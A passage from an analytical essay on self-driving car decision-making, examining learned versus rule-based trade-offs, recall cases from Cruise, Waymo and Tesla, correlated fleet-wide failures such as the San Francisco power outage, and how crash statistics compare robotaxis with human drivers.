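A learned planner, like an experienced driver, responds to cues that nobody listed. In one of Elluswamy's videos, a car ahead begins to spin on a highway, and the Tesla brakes at about 4 metres per second squared before the other car has hit the barrier and bounced back. A good human driver might do the same after noticing that the car was turning too sharply for a lane change. The video shows that the network can anticipate danger in this way, but Tesla chose the video, so it can't be used to estimate how often the network fails to do so.

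A network may also learn the wrong cue. The blogger qwagrox, in *A Debate About the Soul of Autonomous Driving*, suggests that one trained to avoid puddles might instead have learned to avoid dark, shiny patches, and would then swerve round a sheet of black plastic. Elluswamy agrees that false correlations are a central difficulty, since the network must reduce roughly two billion pieces of input to a steering command and an acceleration. More varied data should help, but only if it includes cases where one cue appears without the other.

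The software resembles a human driver least after its release, because the network keeps the same tendencies until the next update. A person who frightens a cyclist may leave more room the next day. Elluswamy describes a Tesla that drove so close to a pedestrian walking a dog that its driver had to intervene. Engineers recreated the scene in a simulator and found that a newer network moved over earlier. One driver's correction can therefore help improve a whole fleet, which no human driver's experience can do. But retraining can also change behaviour in other situations, so engineers have to repeat old tests.

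Learning therefore removes much of the contrast between rules and intuition in how a car responds to a scene, but the whole fleet still settles conflicts in the same way. Learning also makes the trade-offs harder to inspect. Engineers could put the network behind a simulated cyclist, vary the length of the wait and record when the car crosses the centre line. As with a weighted planner, they could then work out how many days of delay the network treats as equal to an injury. But the result would hold only for scenes like those in the test, because a network might treat an injury as equal to 150 days of delay at noon and 40 at dusk, whereas a simple cost function uses the same figure everywhere.

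In *Autonomous Vehicles, Business Ethics, and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic*, the philosopher Brian Berkey accepts that developers will not program a response to each detailed situation. But he argues that the values that would rightly guide direct programming should, "as much as possible", guide the training too. In his view, those values include a fair distribution of risk, which rules out systematically putting a car's occupants first.

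In one of Berkey's cases, a self-driving car with one occupant meets a bus in its lane on a cliffside road. If the car carries on, the bus, which has 31 people on board, has about a 90% chance of going over the cliff. If the car steers into the rock wall, its occupant has about a 10% chance of dying. The expected number of deaths is about 28 if the car carries on and well under one if it steers into the wall. A network that had copied drivers who instinctively protect themselves might carry on, even though no developer had decided that occupants should come first.

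Berkey's view is persuasive, because the people on the bus face the same danger whether the preference came from a line of code or from the choice of training data. But the words "as much as possible" allow for a difference in how much control developers have. They can check that the software enforces a limit written into the planner, but they have to find out by testing whether a network has learned the same limit.

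## Rules applied outside the conditions they were made for

A car can follow its trade-off rule exactly and still drive badly. Every such rule, written or learned, depends on assumptions about traffic speed, the car's surroundings, other people's behaviour and what the car can perceive. If one of these assumptions fails, the planner usually keeps applying the rule, because the rule includes no check on it.

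Suppose a planner may move into the oncoming lane to pass a cyclist whenever that lane is clear for 218 metres, the distance calculated earlier for two cars travelling at 50 kilometres an hour. If a motorcycle approaches at 100, the gap shrinks by 208 metres during a five-second pass, and the car returns to its lane with 10 metres to spare. The car measured the gap correctly and followed the rule, but the required distance was calculated for a slower oncoming vehicle. The German Ethics Commission's road tanker example is similar, because a rule that favours property damage over injury depends on the damage not going on to hurt people.

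A car can also misinterpret the scene, for example by failing to recognise a row of cones, and apply a sound rule to the wrong situation. Better priorities will not correct that error, just as better cameras will not help a car that detects the cones but drives between them anyway.

Outsiders usually can't be sure which of these two faults caused an incident, because companies rarely publish the rule or network behind it. In the United States, a company that finds a safety defect must file a recall report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), even if the remedy is a software update and the cars stay on the road. These reports show what the cars did and what the company changed, but they often give the cause in a single phrase or not at all, so readers have to infer which assumption failed.

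### A pedestrian under the car

The best-documented case is a crash in San Francisco on the night of 2 October 2023 involving a driverless car from Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors. Cruise commissioned a technical investigation from the engineering firm Exponent and released a redacted version of the report with a filing to a California regulator (Cruise, 2024).

A pedestrian crossing against the signal stopped in the lane beside the Cruise car's. A human-driven Nissan hit her there and threw her into the Cruise car's path. The Cruise car ran over her, stopped, and then pulled forward about 20 feet (6 metres) with her underneath. The table lists the main events, timed from the moment the Cruise car hit her.

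| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −4.8 | The car's predicted paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian are consistent with a collision |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian |
| −0.78 | The pedestrian lands in the Cruise car's lane, about 6.5 metres ahead of it |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car's software commands braking and steering |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her at 18.6 miles an hour |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
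| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over, reaching 7.7 miles an hour |
| 5.8 | Wheel slip caused by the trapped pedestrian makes the software stop the car |
| 8.8 | The car comes to its final stop |

The car was trying to reach a minimal risk condition. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the software chose a response to each collision based on who or what the car had hit, which part of the car was struck and how severe the impact seemed. In many cases the car pulled over out of traffic, and in others it stayed where it was. The rule therefore depended on context, and it included the right response for this crash.

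The software chose the wrong response because it misidentified where the impact was. To locate a collision, it relied on the tracked positions of nearby objects just before contact. The pedestrian was lying so close to the front of the car that its lidar sensors could detect only her raised leg, and the software placed her at the side. A frontal collision would have led to an emergency stop, but a side collision led to the less drastic response of stopping in the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software looked for a place to stop further on.

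The pull-over rule assumed that the car had correctly located the person it had hit. Exponent found no failed sensor or computer, and no software fault in the ordinary sense. The car had stopped recognising the pedestrian as a person, but Exponent ruled this out as the reason it dragged her, because the software treated every object that was not a vehicle as a pedestrian when choosing its response.

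Exponent thought an alert human driver would have known there had been some sort of impact and would not have driven on without finding out more. Seeing someone fall in front of the car and then disappear would have been reason enough to stay still, even if the driver didn't know exactly where the pedestrian was.

A human driver would probably not have avoided hitting her in the first place. According to Exponent, drivers take 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, and the car would have needed another 1.1 to 1.2 seconds to stop. Only 2.9 seconds passed between the two impacts. Exponent concluded that the Cruise car might not have avoided her either, even if it had reacted to the first collision. But Exponent's calculations show that a brake command 0.78 seconds before impact would have been early enough, so the software had just over two seconds after the Nissan hit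 her to issue one.

Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, also blames the car's driving before the crash. The car more than doubled its speed while the pedestrian was crossing its lane, because a trained model correctly predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. But the planner checked only whether she or the Nissan would enter the car's path, not whether the two might collide. The car therefore drove as if somebody who had left its lane would stay out of it. A competent driver who saw a pedestrian stranded in front of a moving car in the next lane might well have slowed down.

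Faulty perception explains why the car pulled over, but the trade-off also played some part, since the car moved off a twentieth of a second after stopping.

The car's design gave more weight to clearing the lane immediately than to uncertainty about where the pedestrian was. Suppose, for illustration, that pulling over prevents one serious injury in every 10,000 cases by getting the car out of traffic, but causes one whenever somebody is under the car. Pulling over is then worthwhile only if the chance that somebody is there is below about one in 10,000. The chance is higher than that when the car has just lost track of a pedestrian directly in front of it.

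Cruise wrote an update for the collision software and said that a car with the update would have stayed still. When it filed the recall, which covered 950 systems, it had installed the update only in its supervised test fleet. It planned to update the driverless cars before they returned to service. Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could have recurred every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet would average between two and 20 such collisions over 200 million miles.

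### Water on a fast road

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on into a section it could not cross. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because they might do the same on other higher-speed roads.

Waymo left the space for the cause blank, so we can only infer which assumption failed. One plausible assumption is that slowing down is enough when a car is unsure about water on a fast road. Slowing down rather than stopping is often sensible, because most wet patches are shallow and a car that stops in a fast lane may be hit from behind.

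The same sensor reading can call for different responses in different weather. Suppose a car detects water of unknown depth on the road, and that a needless stop injures somebody once in 10,000 times, while driving into deep water does so once in 100. Stopping is safer if the chance that the water is deep exceeds 1%. If one in 500 such detections is deep water in ordinary weather, the car should slow down and continue. If one in five is deep during a storm, it should stop. A rule tuned in ordinary weather would send the car into deep water during the storm, even though its sensors worked as well as before.

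A competent driver would probably have remembered that it had been raining hard, looked for the kerb or lane markings under the water, noticed whether other cars were turning back, and stopped if the depth was still unclear.

The car detected the water, so a bad trade-off explains this case better than a failure to see it. Limited perception may still have contributed, because a camera or lidar can detect the surface of muddy water much more easily than the road beneath it.

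Waymo's first remedy, on the day of the incident, was to use weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from places and times with a higher risk of flooding on fast roads. This did not change how the cars responded to water. In a letter about the recall in May, NHTSA noted that the final remedy was still under development.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's recalls list 24 occasions in 2026 when its cars entered freeway lanes or construction zones that were closed to traffic. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists the first 13 and covers the June recall of 3,871 vehicles. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes the other 11, which come from the November recall of 4,488 vehicles.

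| Date | Entries | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 11 April | 1 | June |
| 19 April | 5 | June |
| 18 May | 7 | June |
| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | November |
| 9 November | 3 | November |

In April, the cars drove past signs marking freeway ramps in Phoenix as closed and entered pre-planned construction zones. According to Waymo's filing, the cars did not recognise the signs, so faulty perception is the better explanation. The planner presumably treated a ramp as open if its map showed it as open.

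In May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo says the cars may have given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or done both. It does not identify the other hazards or say which cause applied to which car.

The first cause would be a clear example of a priority applied outside the conditions it was made for. On an open freeway, a car that meets debris or a swerving truck is right to move into an empty lane beside it. That depends on the lane being empty by chance. Beside a construction zone, the lane is empty because people are working in it. A planner that always ranked the hazard above the cones would enter the closed lane to avoid even a slight danger, just as a car following a strict order of rules would cross the centre line to save one second behind the cyclist. But Waymo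 may also be using "prioritizing" to describe a tendency that its planner learned in training, in which case nobody wrote such a ranking.

A competent driver would have treated the cones almost as a wall. Drivers sometimes stray into construction zones, especially at night, but one who saw workers or parked machinery ahead would slow down at once and look for a way out.

The June remedy dealt with both possible causes. Waymo improved how its cars recognise construction zones, gave the zones more priority over other hazards and made the cars slow down when they might be inside one. It also improved its handling of planned closures and let remote staff do more to help. Freeway driving resumed on 25 June, and every car had the new software by 29 June.

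The entries in October and November show that this was not enough. The table has 13 entries in the 38 days before the remedy and 11 in the 40 days after it, but these counts cannot show whether the cars improved, because Waymo restricted freeway driving for part of the first period. A fair comparison would need the number of freeway miles or, better, the number of closures the cars passed. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo attributed the later entries to unusual circumstances and knew of no collisions or injuries.

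California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the department cited repeated entries into active construction zones despite earlier corrections, including entries by three cars on Highway 101 near Burlingame. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) dates the Burlingame entries to 5 November, so those three cars may be among the eight in the table and separate from the three on 9 November.

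The department also cited an incident on Highway 280, where police were using a rolling roadblock, with patrol cars slowing down together to hold back traffic and clear the road ahead. A Waymo car tried to pass them and, according to Rivers, briefly drove onto the shoulder. No published account identifies the rule behind this. The car behaved as if the patrol cars were ordinary slow vehicles with room beside them, but a competent driver would have understood that they were driving slowly on purpose.

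Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all its markets. At the end of November, the company was still working on a permanent fix. California's restriction will last until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*.

### An officer hidden from view

Waymo's other November recall concerned junctions where a police officer directs traffic by hand. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that drivers at such a junction may have to ignore the normal rules and obey the officer. The recall came after a collision involving a Waymo car that had been following an officer's directions when something briefly hid the officer from view.

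Rivers describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. The car therefore most likely stopped for the officer, lost sight of the signal and moved off under the normal rules. If so, the software treated an instruction as over once the car could no longer see the person who had given it.

If a bus blocks the view of the officer, a competent driver remembers that the officer is still there and waits for a new signal. The Cruise car lacked this kind of memory when it acted as if a pedestrian who had vanished from its sensors was no longer there.

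The software seems to have lacked a rule for how long to rely on an observation that the car can no longer confirm. Faulty perception does not describe this case very well, since no sensor can detect an officer through a bus, and neither does a bad trade-off, since the software apparently gave the officer's signal priority while the signal was visible.

Such a rule also involves a trade-off, because a car that waited forever for an officer who had left would block the junction. As an invented example, suppose that officers direct traffic for ten more minutes on average after the car loses sight of them, and that the chance of one still being there after t seconds is e^(−t/600). Five seconds after the car loses sight of the officer, the chance is 99%, so the car should wait. After ten minutes it is 37%, and the car should probably have asked for help long before then.

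Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November, about two weeks before it announced the recall. The update is meant to improve how the cars respond to manual commands from police and other emergency staff.

### Bus lanes in China

Driving habits can also fail when a company takes them to another country. In February 2025, Tesla released a version of its supervised driving system in China. Drivers soon filmed it using bus lanes and bicycle lanes that were closed to cars, and some reported being fined.

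Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, told investors in January 2025 that bus lanes were among the biggest challenges in China, because cars may use them only at certain hours and a driver who gets the hours wrong is fined automatically. The habit of moving into a free lane that leads the right way works only if the lane is open to cars. This is true of most lanes in most places, so a network can learn the habit without learning the exception for bus lanes.

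A competent local driver would check the hours on the sign, but a competent visitor might well make the same mistake as the car, so this case has more to do with local knowledge than with judgement. The videos cannot show whether the network misread the signs, ignored them or had never learned what they meant. Unlike in the robotaxi cases, the driver was still responsible for supervising the car.

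Musk said that Tesla could not take its videos out of China and that the US government would not let it train the system there. Tesla therefore used simulation and internet videos of Chinese streets. More local examples should help, but developers can write down a timetable for bus lanes more easily than a network can learn it. The timetable would fit well into the rulebooks that Censi and colleagues proposed, in which each country adds its own rules to a common base.

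### Keeping cars out of difficult conditions

The quickest remedy is to narrow the operational design domain. Waymo did this within a day of the flood incident, without having to work out how a car should judge water depth. It is a sensible first step when the dangerous conditions are easy to identify and the company can stop driving in them for a while.

When a company suspends freeway rides, people lose the service or get a slower one. The Miami Herald's *Waymo suspends all freeway rides over safety* reports that an earlier pause affected San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami, while other driving continued. A trip that would have used a freeway may then go through city streets, where the car meets more junctions, cyclists and pedestrians. A company should consider this possible added risk to other people as well as the risk that the suspension removes for construction workers on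 the freeway.

Narrowing the domain also works only if the car or its operator can tell where the domain ends. A weather forecast, for example, does not give the depth of water in a particular underpass. Narrowing the domain would hardly have been possible in the case of the Cruise crash, because the car was driving at less than 20 miles an hour on an ordinary city street, and a company that excluded such streets would have no city service left.

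### Adding exceptions

Developers can instead make the rule depend on more context. The car could slow down for water in ordinary weather and stop for it in a storm, or wait for an officer who has disappeared behind a bus. This keeps more of the service running and is closer to what a good driver does.

Each exception to a rule adds something that the car has to detect. If a response depends on ten facts and the car gets each one right 99% of the time, independently of the others, it gets all ten right about 90% of the time. Cruise's software, for example, distinguished frontal from side collisions so that it could respond better to each. Because of that distinction, when the software got one position wrong, the car pulled over instead of making an emergency stop. A simpler rule, to stay still after hitting any pedestrian, would have been safer that night.

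The simpler rule is also risky, because a car that stays in its lane may cause another collision or block an ambulance. Koopman notes that Cruise was already in conflict with San Francisco over cars that obstructed emergency crews and traffic. That conflict may help explain why Cruise's engineers wanted cars to pull over, although neither Koopman nor Exponent draws that connection.

Exceptions can also conflict with one another. A car should keep out of a closed lane, but an officer may wave it through the cones. It should wait for an officer's signal, but an ambulance behind it may need the space. With 15 exceptions there are 105 pairs that might conflict, and developers have to test the combinations as well as each exception alone. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) covers cars that moved off too early beside stopped school buses. It also mentions features that keep cars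 from impeding priority vehicles, which may point to a conflict of this kind.

Developers can reduce the number of exceptions by choosing a cautious default for when the car loses track of something important. After a collision, the car could assume that a pedestrian it can no longer detect is still nearby until it has evidence otherwise. At a junction, it could assume the same about a police officer directing traffic. This default suits a car that has already stopped, because waiting a little longer usually does little harm. It is much less suitable on a freeway, where stopping is dangerous.

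### Asking a remote human

A person looking through the car's cameras may understand at once what the software has missed. Cruise's remote staff saw the pedestrian on the hood of the car and heard the bumps. They connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but by then it was pulling over.

Koopman argues that the car should have needed their approval before it moved again. Waiting would have added only a small risk, which is well worth accepting when somebody may be under the car. If staying in the lane for ten minutes causes one serious injury in 10,000 cases, as in the earlier invented example, staying for 30 seconds causes about one in 200,000.

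Remote help is much less useful to a moving car. At 65 miles an hour, a car travels about 145 metres in five seconds, so it could be deep inside a construction zone before anyone answered. Waymo's June remedy therefore gives remote staff a larger role after a car has entered a zone, but the software still has to recognise the cones in time to keep the car out.

The software must also detect when it needs human help. The Cruise software had wrongly classified the crash as a side collision, which gave it no reason to wait for advice. A lower threshold for requesting help would catch more such errors but would require more staff. If each of Waymo's 4,488 cars requested two minutes of help every hour, about 150 people would have to be responding at any moment. That average assumes that requests are spread evenly over the hour, but an event such as the San Francisco power failure of December 2025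 can cause many cars to request help at once.

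## When every vehicle makes the same error

A correlated failure happens when many vehicles fail together from the same cause. The cause may be a fault in their software, an outside event that affects every car in an area, or a problem with a service they all depend on, such as remote assistance.

### The same average, a different worst day

Suppose, for illustration, that each car in a fleet of 4,488 stops in the road with probability 1 in 1,000 on any given day. The average is then about 4.5 stopped cars a day, whatever makes them stop. The spread around that average depends on how closely the cars' failures are linked. With N cars, a daily probability p and a correlation ρ between any two cars, the standard deviation (roughly, how far a typical day lies from the average) is

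√(N · p · (1 − p) · (1 + (N − 1) · ρ))

When ρ is 0, each car stops for its own reasons. When ρ is 1, either every car stops or none does.

| Causes | Average per day | Standard deviation | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent (ρ = 0) | 4.5 | 2.1 | Between 1 and 9 cars on 97 days in 100 |
| Weakly linked (ρ = 0.01) | 4.5 | 14 | Many quiet days and some very bad ones |
| One shared cause (ρ = 1) | 4.5 | 142 | No cars on 999 days in 1,000, all 4,488 on the other |

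A crew that can retrieve 15 cars a day would be overwhelmed about once in 140 years if the causes were independent. With one shared cause, this would happen about once in three years, and the crew would then have 4,488 cars to move. A correlation of 0.01 is too small to notice by watching two cars, but it makes the standard deviation across the fleet nearly seven times as large.

Human drivers' accidents can also share a cause, as when many drivers skid on black ice on the same morning. But drivers travel at different speeds and react differently, which makes their accidents less correlated. Cars in a fleet use the same planner, so if one mishandles a situation, any other that meets it is likely to mishandle it too.

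### The San Francisco power failure

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut off power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars followed a rule to treat a junction with dark signals as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. In some cases a car also requested confirmation from a remote assistant that it could cross safely, and waited for the answer.

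For one car on an ordinary day, this is a good trade-off, because a short wait does little harm and a wrong decision at a busy junction could injure somebody. But the wait is short only if few other cars are sending requests, and a power failure makes them all send requests at once.

Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to the state's Public Utilities Commission that the first signals went dark around noon and that its cars had no notable trouble for some hours. At about 5 pm, confirmation requests rose far above the usual number, answers slowed, and some cars stayed waiting at junctions. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm and resumed it the next day.

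A small overload is enough to cause long waits. In an invented example, the staff on duty can answer 20 requests a minute and the cars send 25. The backlog grows by five a minute and reaches 275 after 55 minutes. A request sent then will wait nearly 14 minutes for an answer, although the staff are still answering requests at four-fifths of the rate at which they arrive.

Between noon and 11 pm, the 829 Waymo cars driving in the affected area recorded 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which the car could not go on without outside help. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. The total overstates the effect of the dark signals because it includes cars held up by congestion and other drivers. Waymo at first treated the number as confidential.

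Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a public account of the day, adds that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals. The company said it had set up the confirmation protocol "out of an abundance of caution during our early deployment" and was now adapting it to the size of the fleet. So the rule for crossing a dark junction worked most of the time, but the confirmation protocol failed because Waymo had kept it while the fleet grew.

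The disruption largely affected people outside the cars. According to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA), at least 63 cars had to be retrieved by hand. At least three directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. The Voice of San Francisco reports from a city hearing in March 2026 that emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and that one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. Waymo had about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, but would not disclose the ratio of remote staff to cars.

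### Whose failure it was

Koopman told Fortune that this looked like an "operational management failure", not a fault in the cars' software, and that Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as its cars began to have trouble. By Waymo's timeline, it suspended the service less than an hour after the surge in requests, which is slow but not scandalous. However, the head of the city's emergency department told the hearing that problems with the cars began almost immediately after the power went out. If that is right, Waymo missed several hours of warning. The company said it had not cancelled trips in progress because it wanted passengers to reach their destinations. That aim was reasonable, but it also kept cars on the streets for longer.

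Koopman also asked what would have happened in an earthquake. He and the engineer Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, argue in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* that operators should need further permits once their fleets pass a certain size. This follows from the arithmetic above, because a regulator who approves a car after watching it drive has learned very little about what 800 of them will do when they all need help at once.

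In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith questions whether a car that waits in a live lane has reached a minimal risk condition. Smith has argued for years that SAE International's definition of that term should set a minimum standard for such stops. In Smith's view, a system that simply pauses in traffic, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs at Level 3 instead of Level 4, because it relies on a person to get it out of trouble.

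Smith's other criticism concerns how companies handle requests. Before Waymo explained what had happened, Smith suggested three possible causes: the cars had lost their wireless connection, they had rejected the advice they got, or the company had managed the queue badly. Waymo's account fits an overloaded queue. Images from that evening showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis, so the order of the answers mattered. If one car blocks three others, an assistant who answers one of the three first cannot get it moving. A system that treats every car as a separate case cannot put the requests in the right order.

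Waymo now has an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic signals and can mark a region as blacked out. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, quotes a Waymo director as saying that cars in such a region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance". This removes the bottleneck, but also the second opinion that Waymo once thought worth having. It also works only if the message reaches the cars, which an earthquake could prevent.

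A fleet can stop without any outside event. On 31 March 2026, at least 100 robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped on the roads of Wuhan. Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) reports that some passengers stayed inside for nearly two hours. The doors opened, but some were afraid to step out into heavy traffic. Gioino (2026) notes that cars had stalled on overpasses and elevated roads. The police gave no detail beyond "system failure", so the fault may have been in the cars, in a central service or in the connection between them.

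### Two cars and one towed truck

A correlated failure can involve as few as two cars. On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a backwards-facing pickup, which sat at an angle across a turning lane and a traffic lane, when a Waymo car hit the pickup. The tow truck kept driving, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup.

Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) reports that the software wrongly predicted the pickup's path because the pickup was pointing one way and moving another. Nobody was hurt, neither car had a passenger and the damage was minor. The recall, filed in February 2024, was Waymo's first. It covered about 444 vehicles, according to Fronteras Desk's *Waymo issues recall after 2 vehicles collide with same tow truck*.

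If one human driver misjudges an oddly towed truck, the next may well judge it correctly. If one driver in 100 would hit the truck, the chance that two particular drivers would both hit it is one in 10,000. For two cars with the same software approaching in the same way, the chance is close to one in 100, because whatever caused the first car's error will probably cause the same error in the second. The second crash is therefore strong evidence that the first was not due to chance timing or position.

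Because the cars shared the same software, Waymo could also fix the error quickly. It began installing a corrected version nine days after the crashes and had it in every car by 12 January 2024.

### A repair that did not end the problem

American drivers must stop for a school bus that shows flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing. Waymo had long equipped its cars with features that kept them from impeding buses and other priority vehicles. These features did no harm near school buses until a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. After that, when some cars had stopped or were stopping for a school bus, the software treated the car as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on.

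Waymo told NHTSA that it knew of 12 traffic citations for this behaviour in the seven weeks to 14 November 2025, and of no collisions. Its engineers found the cause in October. The corrected software prioritised staying still for a school bus over getting out of the way, and reached all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. The recall followed in December.

The fault came from combining two parts of the software, and the whole fleet had it within weeks. Neither part was obviously wrong by itself, since a car should avoid blocking a bus and better predictions normally help.

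Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the Austin school district counted five more incidents in November of Waymo cars illegally passing school buses, after software updates that the company had said would resolve the issue. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars away from schools at the start and end of the day until the company could be sure they would obey the law, a measure that would have protected the children whether or not the software worked.

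The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a later incident with a different cause. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. It asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. The car had been more careful than those around it until a human gave it the wrong answer, and no change to the car's priorities would have prevented that mistake.

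In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, a review of whether a repair was adequate, covering 2,895 vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the school bus incidents came after Waymo said the repair was complete. The Austin school district had documented 19 violations. In one, a car stopped briefly and then moved off while a student was crossing. Atlanta's schools had recorded six violations. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), the regulator is keeping the total confidential, and Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

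The repair may have made a difference even though most of the incidents came after it. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months, and many more months have passed since. Ten incidents in those two months and 15 in the following year, for example, would put most of them after the repair, although the monthly rate would have fallen by three-quarters. But the repair did not end the behaviour, and when a company can update every car in 12 days, a repair that it wrongly believes has solved the problem also reaches every car. Waymo's second recall for closed freeway lanes, five months after the first, is a similar case.

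Developers can limit the damage from a bad release by sending it to a few cars first. In a fleet of 4,488, a fault that stopped every car with the new software would stop 224 if only 5% had it. But a small group of cars encounters rare situations less often. At the rate of the school-bus citations, 5% of the fleet could have expected 0.6 citations in seven weeks, so a trial of that size would more likely than not have produced none. Gradual release also doesn't help with a power failure, which affects old software as much as new.

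### The crash record

The strongest argument for a uniform fleet is that every car benefits if their shared way of driving is good. Waymo publishes a comparison with human drivers that covers 271.3 million driverless miles to June 2026 in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Its cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers, which is 82% fewer. These figures include crashes regardless of who was at fault. Waymo's cars were also in 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death.

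| Kind of injury crash | Waymo | Expected with human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | About 180 | About 1,020 | 82% |
| Between vehicles at intersections | 15 | 404 | 96% |
| One vehicle into the back of another | 88 | 169 | 48% |
| With a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% |
| With a cyclist | 9 | 65 | 86% |
| With a motorcyclist | 8 | 43 | 82% |

Waymo counted its own crashes from the reports it must file with NHTSA. The human figures come from police records and mileage data for passenger vehicles in the same areas. Waymo weighted these figures towards the districts where its cars drive most. It also raised the human injury figures, because drivers fail to report an estimated 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74%. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed journal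 paper by Waymo's researchers, describes the method, and anyone can download the data.

The result varies with the benchmark. Waymo's injury-crash rate was similar in San Francisco (0.67) and Los Angeles (0.86), but the reduction relative to human drivers was 90% in the first and 65% in the second, mainly because the human rate is much higher in San Francisco. The benchmark also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Waymo explains that nobody records how many miles sober and attentive people drive, so it cannot calculate a crash rate for them. The comparison therefore supports the claim that the cars improve on present traffic, but does not show how they compare with the "careful and competent" driver of British law.

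Researchers outside Waymo have reached a similar result with older data. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It removed duplicates and trivial incidents and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers, and 81% fewer injury crashes. For all reportable crashes, the reduction was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers. The estimates rest on 64 driverless crashes and on the researchers' judgement about which ones people would report, but they make it hard to dismiss the safety benefit as the product of Waymo's own choices.

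Deaths are still too rare to show whether robotaxis are safer than human drivers. *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) cites a researcher who divided Waymo's first 127 million miles by its two fatal crashes and got a worse rate than the national average of about one death in 80 million miles. Waymo was not directly responsible for either crash. At the national rate, 127 million miles would bring about 1.6 deaths on average, and two or more would occur by chance nearly half the time. Koopman estimates that a clear comparison needs about 2 billion miles.

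### Rare shared errors in an average

An average crash rate is good evidence about errors that occur separately, because every mile gives another chance to observe one, but it is poor evidence about errors that affect the whole fleet at once. In the shared-cause example, the fleet has a 69% chance of going a whole year without a stopped car. Its record would then look perfect, although its long-run average is the same as that of the fleet with independent failures.

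Adding more cars does little to show how often an error will stop the whole fleet. A thousand cars on one day give a thousand chances to observe an error confined to one car, but only one chance to observe an error that stops them all. After 1,000 days without such an event, we can be 95% confident only that it happens less often than about once in 330 days, even if the fleet has driven hundreds of millions of miles in that time.

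Pooling data from different software releases also hides short-lived faults. Suppose that Waymo's cars drive 4 million miles a week and that a bad update makes injury crashes ten times as frequent for one week. The cars would have about 27 injury crashes that week instead of three. Added to the 271.3 million miles already driven, that week would lower the published reduction from 82% to 80%. Koopman therefore thinks companies should "reset the odometer" after major updates. That would expose a bad release sooner, but after a month at the same mileage each release would have only 16 million miles of data, far too few to judge serious injuries. It makes sense to publish both the pooled figure and a separate figure for each release.

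These limits do not cancel the benefit. Waymo says its cars have avoided 841 injury crashes. To offset that, a shared error would have to cause 841 additional injury crashes, or nearly one for every five cars in a fleet of 4,488. No recorded error has caused close to that many. Fleet-wide failures so far have mostly left cars stopped, which is usually less dangerous than other failures.

### Who is counted

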